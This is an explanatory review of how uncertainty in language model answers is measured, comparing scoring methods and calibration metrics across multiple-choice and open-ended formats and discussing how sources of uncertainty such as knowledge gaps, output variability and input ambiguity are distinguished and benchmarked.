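# Measuring uncertainty in language model answers across multiple-choice and open-ended formats

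## How uncertainty in a model's answer is measured

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and adds one of them to the text, repeating until the answer is complete. Wrong answers usually read as smoothly as right ones, so researchers have looked for a score that shows how far to trust each answer. This field is called uncertainty quantification. A system with such a score can answer when the score is good enough and otherwise decline, search for evidence or hand the question to a person.

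Most tests of uncertainty scores use questions with known answers, in one of two formats. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the possible answers and the model picks one. In the open-ended format, the model sees only the question and writes its own answer. Researchers can observe different things in each format, so a score that works well in one can give odd results in the other.

### One question in two formats

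*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, uses the question "Who was the first president of the United States?" as an example. The multiple-choice version lists (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson, and ends with the word "Answer:". The researcher reads off the model's probabilities for the three letters as the next token and, if other tokens also have some probability, rescales the three to sum to one. The result might be 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, which is a complete distribution over the possible answers from a single run of the model.

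Without a list of options, the model might write "George Washington", "Washington", or "George Washington, the first US president". Each of these strings has its own probability, and there are too many possible strings to enumerate. Researchers can still observe the text, the probabilities of its tokens (where the provider reveals them), and the answers the model gives when asked again. If the software draws each token at random according to its probability, instead of always taking the most likely one, the answers can vary between runs, and ten or twenty such samples can approximate the full distribution.

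Kadavath and colleagues considered showing the model the answer options crucial to the good calibration they found, because choosing a letter avoids splitting an answer's probability among paraphrases. However, a probability of 0.90 only reflects how likely Washington is compared with the other listed names. When one of those names is Michael Jackson, the model needs little knowledge of history to favor Washington.

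### Uncertainty about a question, confidence in an answer

In the example, 0.90 belongs to Washington and 0.05 to Obama. These are confidences: each says how likely one particular answer is to be correct. Uncertainty describes how spread out the whole set of answers is, and its usual measure is entropy,

$$H=-\sum_{a} p(a)\,\ln p(a),$$

where the sum runs over the possible answers $a$. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when all answers are equally likely. For the three letters it is 0.39, out of a possible 1.10.

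That 0.39 stays the same whichever answer the model gives. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, write uncertainty as $U(x)$, a function of the question $x$ alone, and confidence as $C(x,s)$, a function of the question and a particular answer $s$. They object to earlier work that used $U$ to predict whether a given answer was right, and in their experiments confidence predicted this more reliably. For example, random sampling from the distribution above returns Obama one time in twenty, and $U$ is still low even though that answer is wrong.

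Confidence can be checked against whether an answer is right. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that uncertainty has no ground truth, so nobody can look up how spread out a model's answers should have been. Researchers instead test uncertainty scores against correctness, as 146 of the 159 papers in the survey do. This is reasonable when the spread comes from missing knowledge, but much less so when the question has several right answers or more than one reading.

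### Four families of score

**Token scores** take the model's probabilities at face value. The probability of an answer $s$ with tokens $s_1,\dots,s_L$ is the product

$$P(s\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}P(s_i\mid s_{<i},x),$$

where $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens already written. An option letter has one factor. A written answer has many, and since none exceeds one, the product shrinks as the answer grows. If every token has probability 0.9, a three-token answer scores 0.73 and a ten-token answer 0.35, though nothing about the longer one makes it less likely to be true.

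The common fix is to average the log-probabilities instead of adding them, which gives both answers 0.9. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this length normalization in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but concede that it has little theoretical justification. It also gives filler words as much weight as the name or date that determines whether the answer is right. In a large comparison, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) found that token scores, though crude, are hard to beat on short outputs. They complain that many studies leave this baseline out.

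**Agreement among samples** is the natural alternative when answers are free text. The best-known version, semantic entropy, comes from Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers share a group if each implies the other in the context of the question, a judgment that Kuhn and colleagues leave to a much smaller language model trained for the purpose.
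3. Add up the probabilities within each group and take the entropy over groups.

"Semantic Uncertainty" gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and assigns probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The entropy over these three strings is 0.94, which suggests serious doubt. If the first two answers are combined because they mean the same thing, the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

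When token probabilities are unavailable, Farquhar and colleagues count the samples in each group of answers with the same meaning. A prompt in Kadavath and colleagues' study lists five answers to the question of who was the third president: Thomas Jefferson twice, and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. The shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the discrete semantic entropy is 1.33. A group's share can also serve as a measure of confidence, which here is 0.4 for Jefferson.

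Hard grouping has its own trouble, since a grouping error feeds straight into the entropy and some answers are only half alike. Asked which city Zeus was patron god of, a model might say "Olympia" once and "Greece" another time. Lin and colleagues therefore give every pair of samples a similarity between 0 and 1, treat the samples as a network with these similarities as the strengths of its links, and compute

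$$U=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max(0,\,1-\lambda_k),$$

where $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$ are the eigenvalues of the network's normalized Laplacian, a matrix that encodes how well connected it is. The result works as a continuous count of meanings. It equals 1 if all $m$ samples agree completely and $m$ if no two have anything in common.

Repeated sampling detects uncertainty only when the model's answers vary. Farquhar and colleagues target what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random seed, and they say the method does not help with errors a model makes consistently. If a model has learned a popular misconception in training, ten samples out of ten will repeat it and the entropy will be zero. When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter straight away, repeated sampling uses extra computation to estimate probabilities that the researcher could read off directly.

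**Verbalized confidence** is measured by asking the model how confident it is, either as a percentage or as a phrase from a fixed scale. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and maps them to evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. This method works for both multiple-choice and open-ended questions, with any model that can follow instructions. But the model generates its stated confidence as text, which need not match its internal probabilities.

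In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence from the ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude models of the time was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. On MMLU, a popular set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, its calibration error was 0.17 with letter probabilities and 0.51 with stated percentages. Part of that gap may exist because they scored all four options of each question. Letter probabilities must sum to one, whereas a model asked about each option separately can claim 90% for all four.

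Kadavath and colleagues introduced **P(True)**, in which the model judges a proposed answer. The model first answers the open question, then receives a new prompt with the question, that answer, and the options (A) True and (B) False. The score is the probability it assigns to (A). This converts an open-ended answer into a two-option multiple-choice question, so paraphrase no longer matters and the score comes from a single token.

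Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) scores were close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding solved examples improved the results, and on short-answer tasks, also showing five sampled answers for comparison improved them further (the third-president list comes from that prompt). Vashurin and colleagues found P(True) mostly no better than random on models of 7 and 12 billion parameters, and suspect that these models were too small for the method. Like the other families of methods, P(True) is also sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

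### Scoring the scores

Suppose a model answers twenty questions. Ten answers have a confidence of 0.9, and seven of those are right. The other ten have a confidence of 0.6, and five of those are right.

Calibration asks whether the numbers mean what they say. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

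$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The gaps here are 0.2 and 0.1, each for half the answers, so ECE is 0.15. The formula leaves open how to bin predictions and which answer options to count. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each bin and count only the model's top option, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use bins of equal width and count every option. ECEs from the two studies should not be presented side by side without a warning about these differences.

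The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2.$$

A right answer given with 0.9 confidence has a squared error of 0.01, and a wrong one has 0.81. At 0.6 confidence, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36. The squared errors for the twenty answers add up to 5.1, and their average, the Brier score, is 0.255. Lower scores are better, so the example does slightly worse than a model that assigned 0.5 to every answer, which would score 0.25.

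Discrimination ignores the scale and asks whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that they do, for one right and one wrong answer picked at random, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(f_{\text{right}}>f_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac12\,P(f_{\text{right}}=f_{\text{wrong}}).$$

Pairing each of the twelve right answers with each of the eight wrong ones makes 96 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 35 of them, and 46 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (35 + 23)/96, or about 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

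The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures the same ability by its use. Reject the most uncertain answers one after another, plot the average quality of those that remain, and take the area under the curve. Then compare that area with the one from rejecting at random and the one from an oracle that always rejects the worst answer first:

$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{score}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{oracle}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}.$$

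For the twenty answers, the areas are about 0.67, 0.60 and 0.90, so PRR is about 0.23. PRR can use partial marks, whereas AUROC requires each answer to be marked right or wrong, so PRR is convenient for open-ended answers.

Now keep the same twenty answers, twelve of them right, and change only the confidences.

| Confidences | ECE | Brier | AUROC | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for ten answers, 0.6 for ten | 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
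| 0.6 for everything | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 in place of 0.9 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 if right, 0.98 if wrong | 0.39 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |

A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidences don't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. It still gets a better Brier score than the original confidences. Lowering 0.9 to 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.5 corrects the calibration but doesn't change AUROC or PRR, because the answers stay in the same order. Confidences of 0.99 for correct answers and 0.98 for wrong ones rank the answers perfectly, but would badly mislead anyone who read them as probabilities.

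Current models tend to state nearly the same confidence for every answer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question-answering agents from six AI labs. In that audit, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100 on a 100-point scale. The 123 answers in that band had an average stated confidence of 98.5, and 82.9% of them were correct. A user could rank those answers by stated confidence only if the small differences within the band tracked accuracy. In the audit's "buried" arm, 120 of the 167 wrong answers across the six labs had a stated confidence above 80.

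*When Words Fall Short* (2026) reports several measures for stated confidence on mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an AUROC of 0.686 and an ECE of 0.136, GPT-5 mini 0.638 and 0.181, and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.584 and 0.300. Of these three models, those with better discrimination were also better calibrated, so the two can go together in practice, though none discriminates well.

Brier scores are harder to compare when models differ in accuracy. A model that states its average accuracy $a$ as its confidence in every answer scores $a(1-a)$, which is 0.24 at 60% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%, although in both cases its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports 0.103 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.367 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which did worse than models from the older 2.5 generation. Some of the gap between the two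 3.1 models could be due to the stronger model answering more questions correctly.

Of the 146 papers in Liang and colleagues' survey that test uncertainty against correctness, 81 report only ranking measures such as AUROC and PRR. These measures don't show whether answers given with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time.

The best family of methods depends on the question format, even when methods are judged only on how well they rank answers. Vashurin and colleagues compared nearly thirty methods by PRR. Where token probabilities were available, agreement among samples did best on two open-ended question sets, CoQA and TriviaQA, but fell well behind token scores on the multiple-choice set MMLU. Where only the text was available, verbalized confidence did best on MMLU but trailed other methods on the open-ended sets.

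Sorting all their results by output length shows a similar pattern. For outputs of one or two characters, plain sequence probability had a PRR of 0.71 and semantic entropy 0.64, while for outputs of 86 to 138 characters they had 0.54 and 0.72. Vashurin and colleagues attribute the difference to the short, constrained answers of multiple choice, which leave little room for sampled answers to differ. That is plausible, but MMLU and TriviaQA also contain different questions, and separating the effect of format from that of content would require asking the same questions in both formats.

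## The sources of uncertainty and how they are told apart

Suppose a model answers the same question ten times and gives ten different answers. The semantic entropy is as high as ten samples allow, but it doesn't show why the answers differ. The model may not know the answer, the question may have many right answers, or the model may interpret the question differently from one run to the next. Each cause calls for a different reaction, and researchers have proposed several ways to classify them.

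### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Uncertainty is traditionally divided into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, dice) comes from randomness in whatever produces the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge) comes from what the predictor does not know. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give each answer a 50% probability, just as for the coin. A dictionary would settle what the word means (head), but no reference work would help predict the coin flip.

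Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the true distribution of outcomes $y$ for an input $x$. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of that distribution, usually measured by its entropy, and it remains even when the distribution is known exactly. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about what the distribution is.

A single predicted probability mixes the two. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a predictor that knows a coin is fair, and so gives heads a probability of 1/2. Another predictor knows nothing about the coin and considers every bias $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 equally plausible. It gives heads

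$$\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha=\tfrac12,$$

which is the same number. The difference only appears with evidence. After eight heads in ten tosses, the first predictor still gives heads 0.5, while the second has moved to 9/12, or 0.75.

One way to separate the two kinds is therefore to compare many versions of a model that all fit the training data and count their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. This is difficult with language models because a deployed model is a single set of trained parameters, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. With only one version, there is no disagreement to measure, so this method would count all the uncertainty as aleatoric, including uncertainty about facts the model never learned.

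### Three sources and three responses

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of how uncertainty scores behave on different kinds of question, divides uncertainty by where it comes from.

| Source | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | What does "kichwa" mean in Swahili? | Look it up or abstain |
| Output variability | Name an animal that lives in the desert. | Give any correct answer |
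| Input ambiguity | Who is the president of this country? | Ask the user which country |

A knowledge gap arises when the question is clear and has one right answer, but the model has not learned it. Output variability arises when a clear question has several right answers with different meanings, such as "camel" and "scorpion". Input ambiguity arises when the question leaves out something the answer depends on.

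The last two have counterparts in human language. In *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023) describe how a person interprets a prompt, decides what to convey, and puts it into words. Variation can enter at each step. "The fish is ready to eat" has two interpretations, the opening of a story allows many continuations, and any reply can be worded in many ways. The three-way division leaves out variation in wording because methods such as semantic entropy already group paraphrases together.

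The source of uncertainty matters when a predictor can refuse to answer, wait or gather information. A chatbot, for example, can ask the user or search the web. Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention a common argument that the source doesn't matter if the predictor has to answer anyway, since the best guess is the same whatever the reason for the doubt.

### Hard cases

A fair coin toss is the textbook example of aleatoric uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, points out that no extra context or training data would help a language model predict the toss with better than 50% accuracy. But the toss does not fit the three-way division, because the question is clear, only one answer will turn out right, and there is no fact to look up. The sensible response is to state the odds.

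Whether uncertainty is aleatoric depends on what the predictor can observe. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict a flip better than chance, so the same uncertainty would be epistemic for that person.

Uncertainty over the question is high for both the desert question and the coin. A model that knows many desert animals will vary its answers, and further training won't necessarily stop it. But "camel" is certainly right, so confidence in it should be close to 1, while "heads" has a 50% chance of being right, so confidence in it should be 0.5. For this reason, *Why Don't You Know?* treats output variability as genuine diversity of meaning and not as irreducible noise. The desert question can also involve a knowledge gap. A model that knows little about deserts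 might answer "camel" in one run and "penguin" in the next.

A model may name a country's former president because its training data ended before the last election. Lin, Lan and colleagues classify outdated knowledge as a source of epistemic uncertainty and recommend retrieval, which is surely right. But if the model gives the old name every time, as it might repeat a popular misconception, repeated sampling won't reveal the knowledge gap. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe a similar problem in which repeated tosses reveal a coin's bias only if nobody swaps the coin.

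Most people who ask who the president is mean the current one, so asking them for a year would be unhelpful. One could also call the question ambiguous, since it gives no date and *Why Don't You Know?* lists unclear time references under input ambiguity.

### Where the two divisions fail to line up

In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) classify the ambiguity of the question "Who is the president of this country?" as aleatoric. They call it irreducible because the model could not answer confidently however much it learned about politics. They also advise users to respond to high aleatoric uncertainty by making the question more specific, which reduces the uncertainty.

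Both statements are true because "irreducible" has two meanings here. More training doesn't reduce the uncertainty, but more information about this question does. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show the same effect in a classification problem, where two groups overlap when the predictor has one measurement but separate completely when it has a second. Telling the model that "this country" means the United States is like adding the second measurement.

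Baan and colleagues conclude that the traditional division combines the question of whether uncertainty comes from the data or the model with the separate question of whether anyone can reduce it. For example, variation in people's answers to an annotation task is a property of the data, but clearer instructions can reduce it.

The labels also affect what researchers measure. In a preliminary test, Hou and colleagues put different worked examples in ChatGPT's prompt to make it stand in for several models. The resulting aleatoric scores were barely higher for ambiguous questions than for clear ones. Their own method instead generates several clarifications of the question, collects the model's answers under each, and counts disagreement between the clarified versions as ambiguity. The remaining uncertainty can serve as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty only if ambiguity is the sole aleatoric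 source. That assumption fails for the desert question, which needs no clarification, so the method would attribute all the variety in its answers to missing knowledge.

### Rival schemes

Other researchers divide uncertainty more finely, usually with a practical purpose in mind. Guo, Tsai and Lin (2025), in *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs*, want to help people choose a model or an uncertainty score for a given task. Their method has the model paraphrase the question, clarify the paraphrase if necessary, answer it, and then check the answer. Repeating this several times produces a profile of four numbers:

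- Surface-form uncertainty is how much the wording of the paraphrases differs from the original.
- Aleatoric uncertainty is how far the meaning shifts between paraphrase and clarification.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the checked answers.
- Operational uncertainty, meant to capture slips such as arithmetic mistakes, is the divergence between the first answers and the checked ones.

Guo and colleagues tested whether each score could identify questions that a model answered correctly less than 70% of the time. On three question sets, the epistemic score had an average AUROC between 0.87 and 0.96, and the operational score between 0.55 and 0.84. The surface-form score had an average of 0.50 to 0.61 and the aleatoric score 0.45 to 0.53, which is close to chance. Guo and colleagues suggest that the questions in two of the sets were too short and clear for these two scores to be very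 informative.

That may be so, but then the test can't show whether the aleatoric score measures ambiguity. The surface-form score has a more basic flaw, because it compares questions with each other and doesn't measure whether the rewording changed the answer. The test's design also partly explains the epistemic score's success, since a model that spreads its answers widely can't be right 70% of the time when only one answer counts as correct.

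*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) aims to point developers to the right fix. It keeps input ambiguity and knowledge gaps but replaces output variability with decoding randomness, the variation that comes from sampling tokens at random. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B correctly named the voice of Gomez in an Addams Family cartoon when the software always took the most likely token, but sometimes gave a wrong name under random sampling. A developer can fix this by changing the sampling settings.

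Their measure of input ambiguity is less convincing. They write five paraphrases of a question and check whether the model's answers differ, which tests sensitivity to wording. A faithful paraphrase of "Who is the president of this country?" is just as ambiguous as the original, but if the model assumed the United States every time, the measured ambiguity would be zero.

To measure knowledge gaps, Taparia and colleagues compared five lightly retrained copies of each model. On the trivia set TriviaQA, disagreement among the copies predicted errors no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 for both models tested, while the paraphrase score reached 0.71 and 0.76. Missing knowledge is presumably the main cause of errors on trivia questions, so disagreement among the copies probably doesn't measure knowledge gaps well. The source of uncertainty can be hard to identify even for a single question.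 Gemma consistently gave the wrong title for Walter Matthau's first movie, and Taparia and colleagues accept that the model may have lacked the fact or that the question may have been ambiguous, since "first movie" could mean a first credited role or a first appearance.

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, divide uncertainty by stage of generation. The input $x$ and the model's parameters $\theta$ determine the token probabilities $T$, and the decoding procedure turns these into an answer $y$:

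$$T=P(x,\theta),\qquad y=f_{\text{decoding}}(T).$$

Uncertainty can enter at each stage, which gives input, parameter, token-level and decoding uncertainty. Ou and colleagues sort existing methods by the stage they examine. For example, they place sequence probability at the token level and semantic entropy at both the token level and decoding. This helps an engineer who wants to know what a method can detect, but it doesn't explain why the uncertainty is there. Token probabilities can be spread out because a model knows many desert animals it could name or because it doesn't know what "kichwa" means.

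*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) uses a simpler distinction between factual uncertainty, about whether the content is true, and semantic uncertainty, about how many meanings or continuations a prompt allows. It tests models on multiple-choice questions to separate the two, so some researchers already use question format to help isolate a source of uncertainty.

### Whether to keep the two-way division

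The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that the epistemic–aleatoric division is too limited for agents that converse with users. It first lists seven schools of definition for the two terms, some in direct conflict. For example, suppose a learner has narrowed a yes-or-no problem down to two hypotheses: the outcome is always yes, or it is always no. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it means how many remain, because the learner has ruled out every hypothesis in between.

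Some papers on language models depart even further from the standard definitions. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses a judge model to label a wrong answer "epistemic" if the reasoning is confident, and "aleatoric" if it includes hedging or an admission that the model may not know. Under the standard definitions, such an admission would be a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

Kirchhof and colleagues also cite evidence that estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate in practice. Across a wide range of methods, the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Their example is from image classification, so it is only indirect evidence about language models.

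Their argument about conversation is more specific to chatbots. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter movie came out, without naming a country. The conversation so far does not determine the answer, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask which country the user means, so the uncertainty also looks epistemic. If the chatbot decides not to ask, the uncertainty becomes irreducible again. The label therefore depends on what the chatbot does next. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, took a similar view of engineering risk, calling an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it.

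Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a set of Google queries, are ambiguous. They want researchers to directly study missing information, how agents should ask follow-up questions, and how agents should explain their remaining uncertainty in words.

Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the old terms and ask only that people who use them define them. The terms indicate roughly what a method is for, and the distinction still helps developers decide which training data to collect, since more examples can fill a gap in knowledge but won't make a fair coin predictable.

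Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, also see value in separating reducible from irreducible uncertainty when seeking new data, but they think two words cannot cover all the quantities that researchers have attached to them. They propose to start from the decision at hand. If $\ell(a,z)$ is the loss from taking action $a$ when the truth is $z$, the uncertainty in a belief $p$ is the loss one still expects after choosing the best action:

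$$h[p]=\min_a\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\bigl[\ell(a,z)\bigr].$$

This uncertainty is the variance under squared error and the entropy under logarithmic loss. Suppose instead that the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The coin then has an uncertainty of 0.5, and the desert question has an uncertainty of 0 for any model that is sure about camels, however much its answers vary. These values match common sense better than entropy does.

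The objections count more against the two labels than against separating sources of uncertainty. Lin, Lan and colleagues keep the traditional division because ambiguity calls for clarification and missing knowledge calls for retrieval. *Why Don't You Know?* also focuses on choosing the right response, but sets the division aside because the labels don't reliably indicate which response is needed.

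### What makes a source usable in a benchmark

Researchers can study a source of uncertainty experimentally only if they can induce it on purpose and separate it from the others. Each source should also call for a different action, or there is little point in detecting it. *Why Don't You Know?* chose its three sources on similar grounds, and also required them to be common in real question answering.

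Several candidate sources of uncertainty are unsuitable because they don't call for a distinct reply to the user or because they rarely arise in use. Decoding uncertainty is easy to induce by making sampling more random, but the remedy is to change a software setting, not the reply. Paraphrasing a question induces sensitivity to wording, but a model should respond to the reworded question as it did to the original. A coin toss does call for its own kind of response, but users rarely ask chatbots to predict one.

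Input ambiguity is fairly easy to induce and isolate. A question writer can remove the name or date that the answer to a clear question depends on, as long as the result isn't another clear question with several right answers. Output variability is also easy to induce, by asking for any one member of a group, but it is harder to isolate because the model may not know any members. Checking the answer helps separate the two causes, since a wrong answer is probably due to a knowledge gap.

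A knowledge gap depends on the model, so a question writer can't create one by rewording a question, as they can with ambiguity or multiple right answers. The writer can only ask a clear question with a single answer, which leaves missing knowledge as the main remaining explanation if the model is unsure. *Why Don't You Know?* uses such questions as its baseline and pairs each one with an ambiguous version and a version that has several right answers.

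## Writing questions that induce one source of uncertainty at a time

The dataset behind *Why Don't You Know?* consists of 539 triplets, each with three versions of one question.

| Version | Example | Source it should induce |
|---|---|---|
| Single-answer | Which faction fought for the king in the English Civil War? | Knowledge gap |
| Multi-answer | Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. | Output variability |
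| Underspecified | Which faction fought for the king in that war? | Input ambiguity |

The multi-answer example comes from the study, and the other two illustrate how the rewriting works.

### Making the triplets

The researchers began with 592 questions from MAQA, a collection in which each question has a list of correct answers. To make the single-answer version of a question, they picked one listed answer at random and had OpenAI's GPT-5 add a clue that ruled out the others. For the multi-answer version, GPT-5 only changed the request for the whole list into a request for any one item.

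GPT-5 created the underspecified version from the finished single-answer question, because a multi-answer question would have left two reasons for the answers to vary. It removed one piece of information, typically by replacing a name with a vague phrase, and wrote the question a helpful assistant should ask in response. One example in its instructions concerns Dogri, a language of India's Jammu region. The rewritten question is "Which Indo-Aryan language, mainly spoken in that region, is officially recognized in India?", and the right response is to ask which region.

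Graduate students then checked every question. They searched Google to confirm the answers to single-answer questions. For underspecified questions, they had to confirm that no interpretation was much more likely than the others.

| Version | Accepted | Accepted with edits | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer | 497 | 67 | 28 |
| Multi-answer | 543 | 48 | 1 |
| Underspecified | 348 | 218 | 26 |

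Ambiguous questions were by far the hardest to write. GPT-5 tended either to strip them down to something like "Who said that?" or to leave in so much detail that they were still answerable. Rejecting one version removed the whole triplet, which reduced the number of triplets from 592 to 539.

This work is meant to hold other factors fixed. Earlier datasets mostly cover one source each, so comparing sources would also mean comparing datasets. If the ambiguous questions were about films and the clear ones about chemistry, a difference in scores might only mean that models know more about films. Answer length could also distort the comparison, because it affects token scores. The three versions in each triplet share a topic and call for a short factual answer. The researchers also checked that each model's answers were similar in length across the three versions.

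### Sixteen methods on five models

The main experiment ran 16 uncertainty methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and GPT-4.1. GPT-5 graded the answers. To be correct, a response to a single-answer question had to match the target, and a response to a multi-answer question had to contain only items from the list. A response to an underspecified question was correct only if it asked for clarification, pointed out the ambiguity or declined to answer.

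The four settings were single-answer questions alone, multi-answer questions alone, a mix of single-answer and underspecified questions, and a mix of all three types. Knowledge gaps can still occur in the multi-answer setting. The table gives the average PRR over the five models for six of the methods.

| Method | Single-answer | Multi-answer | Single-answer and underspecified | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
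| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.445 | 0.425 |
| Sequence entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Graph eigenvalues | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 | 0.392 |

Semantic density measures how much of the probability of the sampled answers lies close in meaning to the model's most likely answer. Sequence entropy averages the negative log-probability of several samples. The graph method, by Lin and colleagues, computes a continuous count of meanings. For verbalized confidence, the researchers showed the model its own answer and asked for the probability that the answer was correct.

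Semantic density and verbalized confidence do best when missing knowledge is the only source of uncertainty, and their performance drops most when questions have several right answers. When all three kinds of question are mixed, plain sequence entropy does as well as any more elaborate method.

Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. For GPT-4.1, verbalized confidence had a PRR of 0.855 on single-answer questions, far higher than any other method, but between 0.295 and 0.320 in the other three settings. For Llama 3.3 70B, its PRR dropped from 0.764 on single-answer questions to 0.076 on multi-answer ones. But for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, several methods did slightly better on multi-answer questions than on single-answer ones.

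An appendix adds two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. Token probabilities aren't available for either, so the researchers could test only five methods. The graph method's score fell from 0.729 to 0.405 on multi-answer questions for GPT-5.4 and from 0.506 to 0.314 for GPT-5.6. Counting the distinct meanings among GPT-5.6's samples scored −0.029 on multi-answer questions, slightly worse than rejecting answers at random.

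Verbalized confidence worked better on these two models. With all three kinds of question mixed, its PRR was 0.542 for GPT-5.4 and 0.422 for GPT-5.6, while the next best methods reached 0.385 and 0.277. This reverses the ranking in the table above and suggests that verbalized confidence may be more useful on newer models than on the older five. However, the evidence comes from only two models, and verbalized confidence can't be compared with token scores on either.

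### Errors in opposite directions

Several right answers raise the uncertainty of correct responses. If a model considers $N$ valid answers equally likely, each has probability $1/N$, and the negative log-probability of whichever one it gives is

$$-\ln\frac{1}{N}=\ln N.$$

With ten desert animals to choose from, "camel" scores 2.3, the same as a blind guess among ten candidates. Methods based on agreement have the same problem.

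Models usually settled on one reading of an ambiguous question and answered that, often giving the same answer in every sample. Their uncertainty scores on these questions were lower than on clear questions that they got wrong.

Gemma's token probabilities were, however, somewhat lower on ambiguous questions than on clear ones it got right, though less reliably so than on its ordinary errors. The size of this effect can be estimated from the published AUROC figures. Gemma answered all 539 underspecified questions, so all 539 answers count as wrong, along with 167 wrong answers to single-answer questions. The AUROC of sequence probability in this mixed setting was 0.710, a weighted average of two comparisons. Comparing correct answers with the 167 ordinary errors gave 0.778, so comparing them with the 539 ambiguous cases must have given about 0.69.

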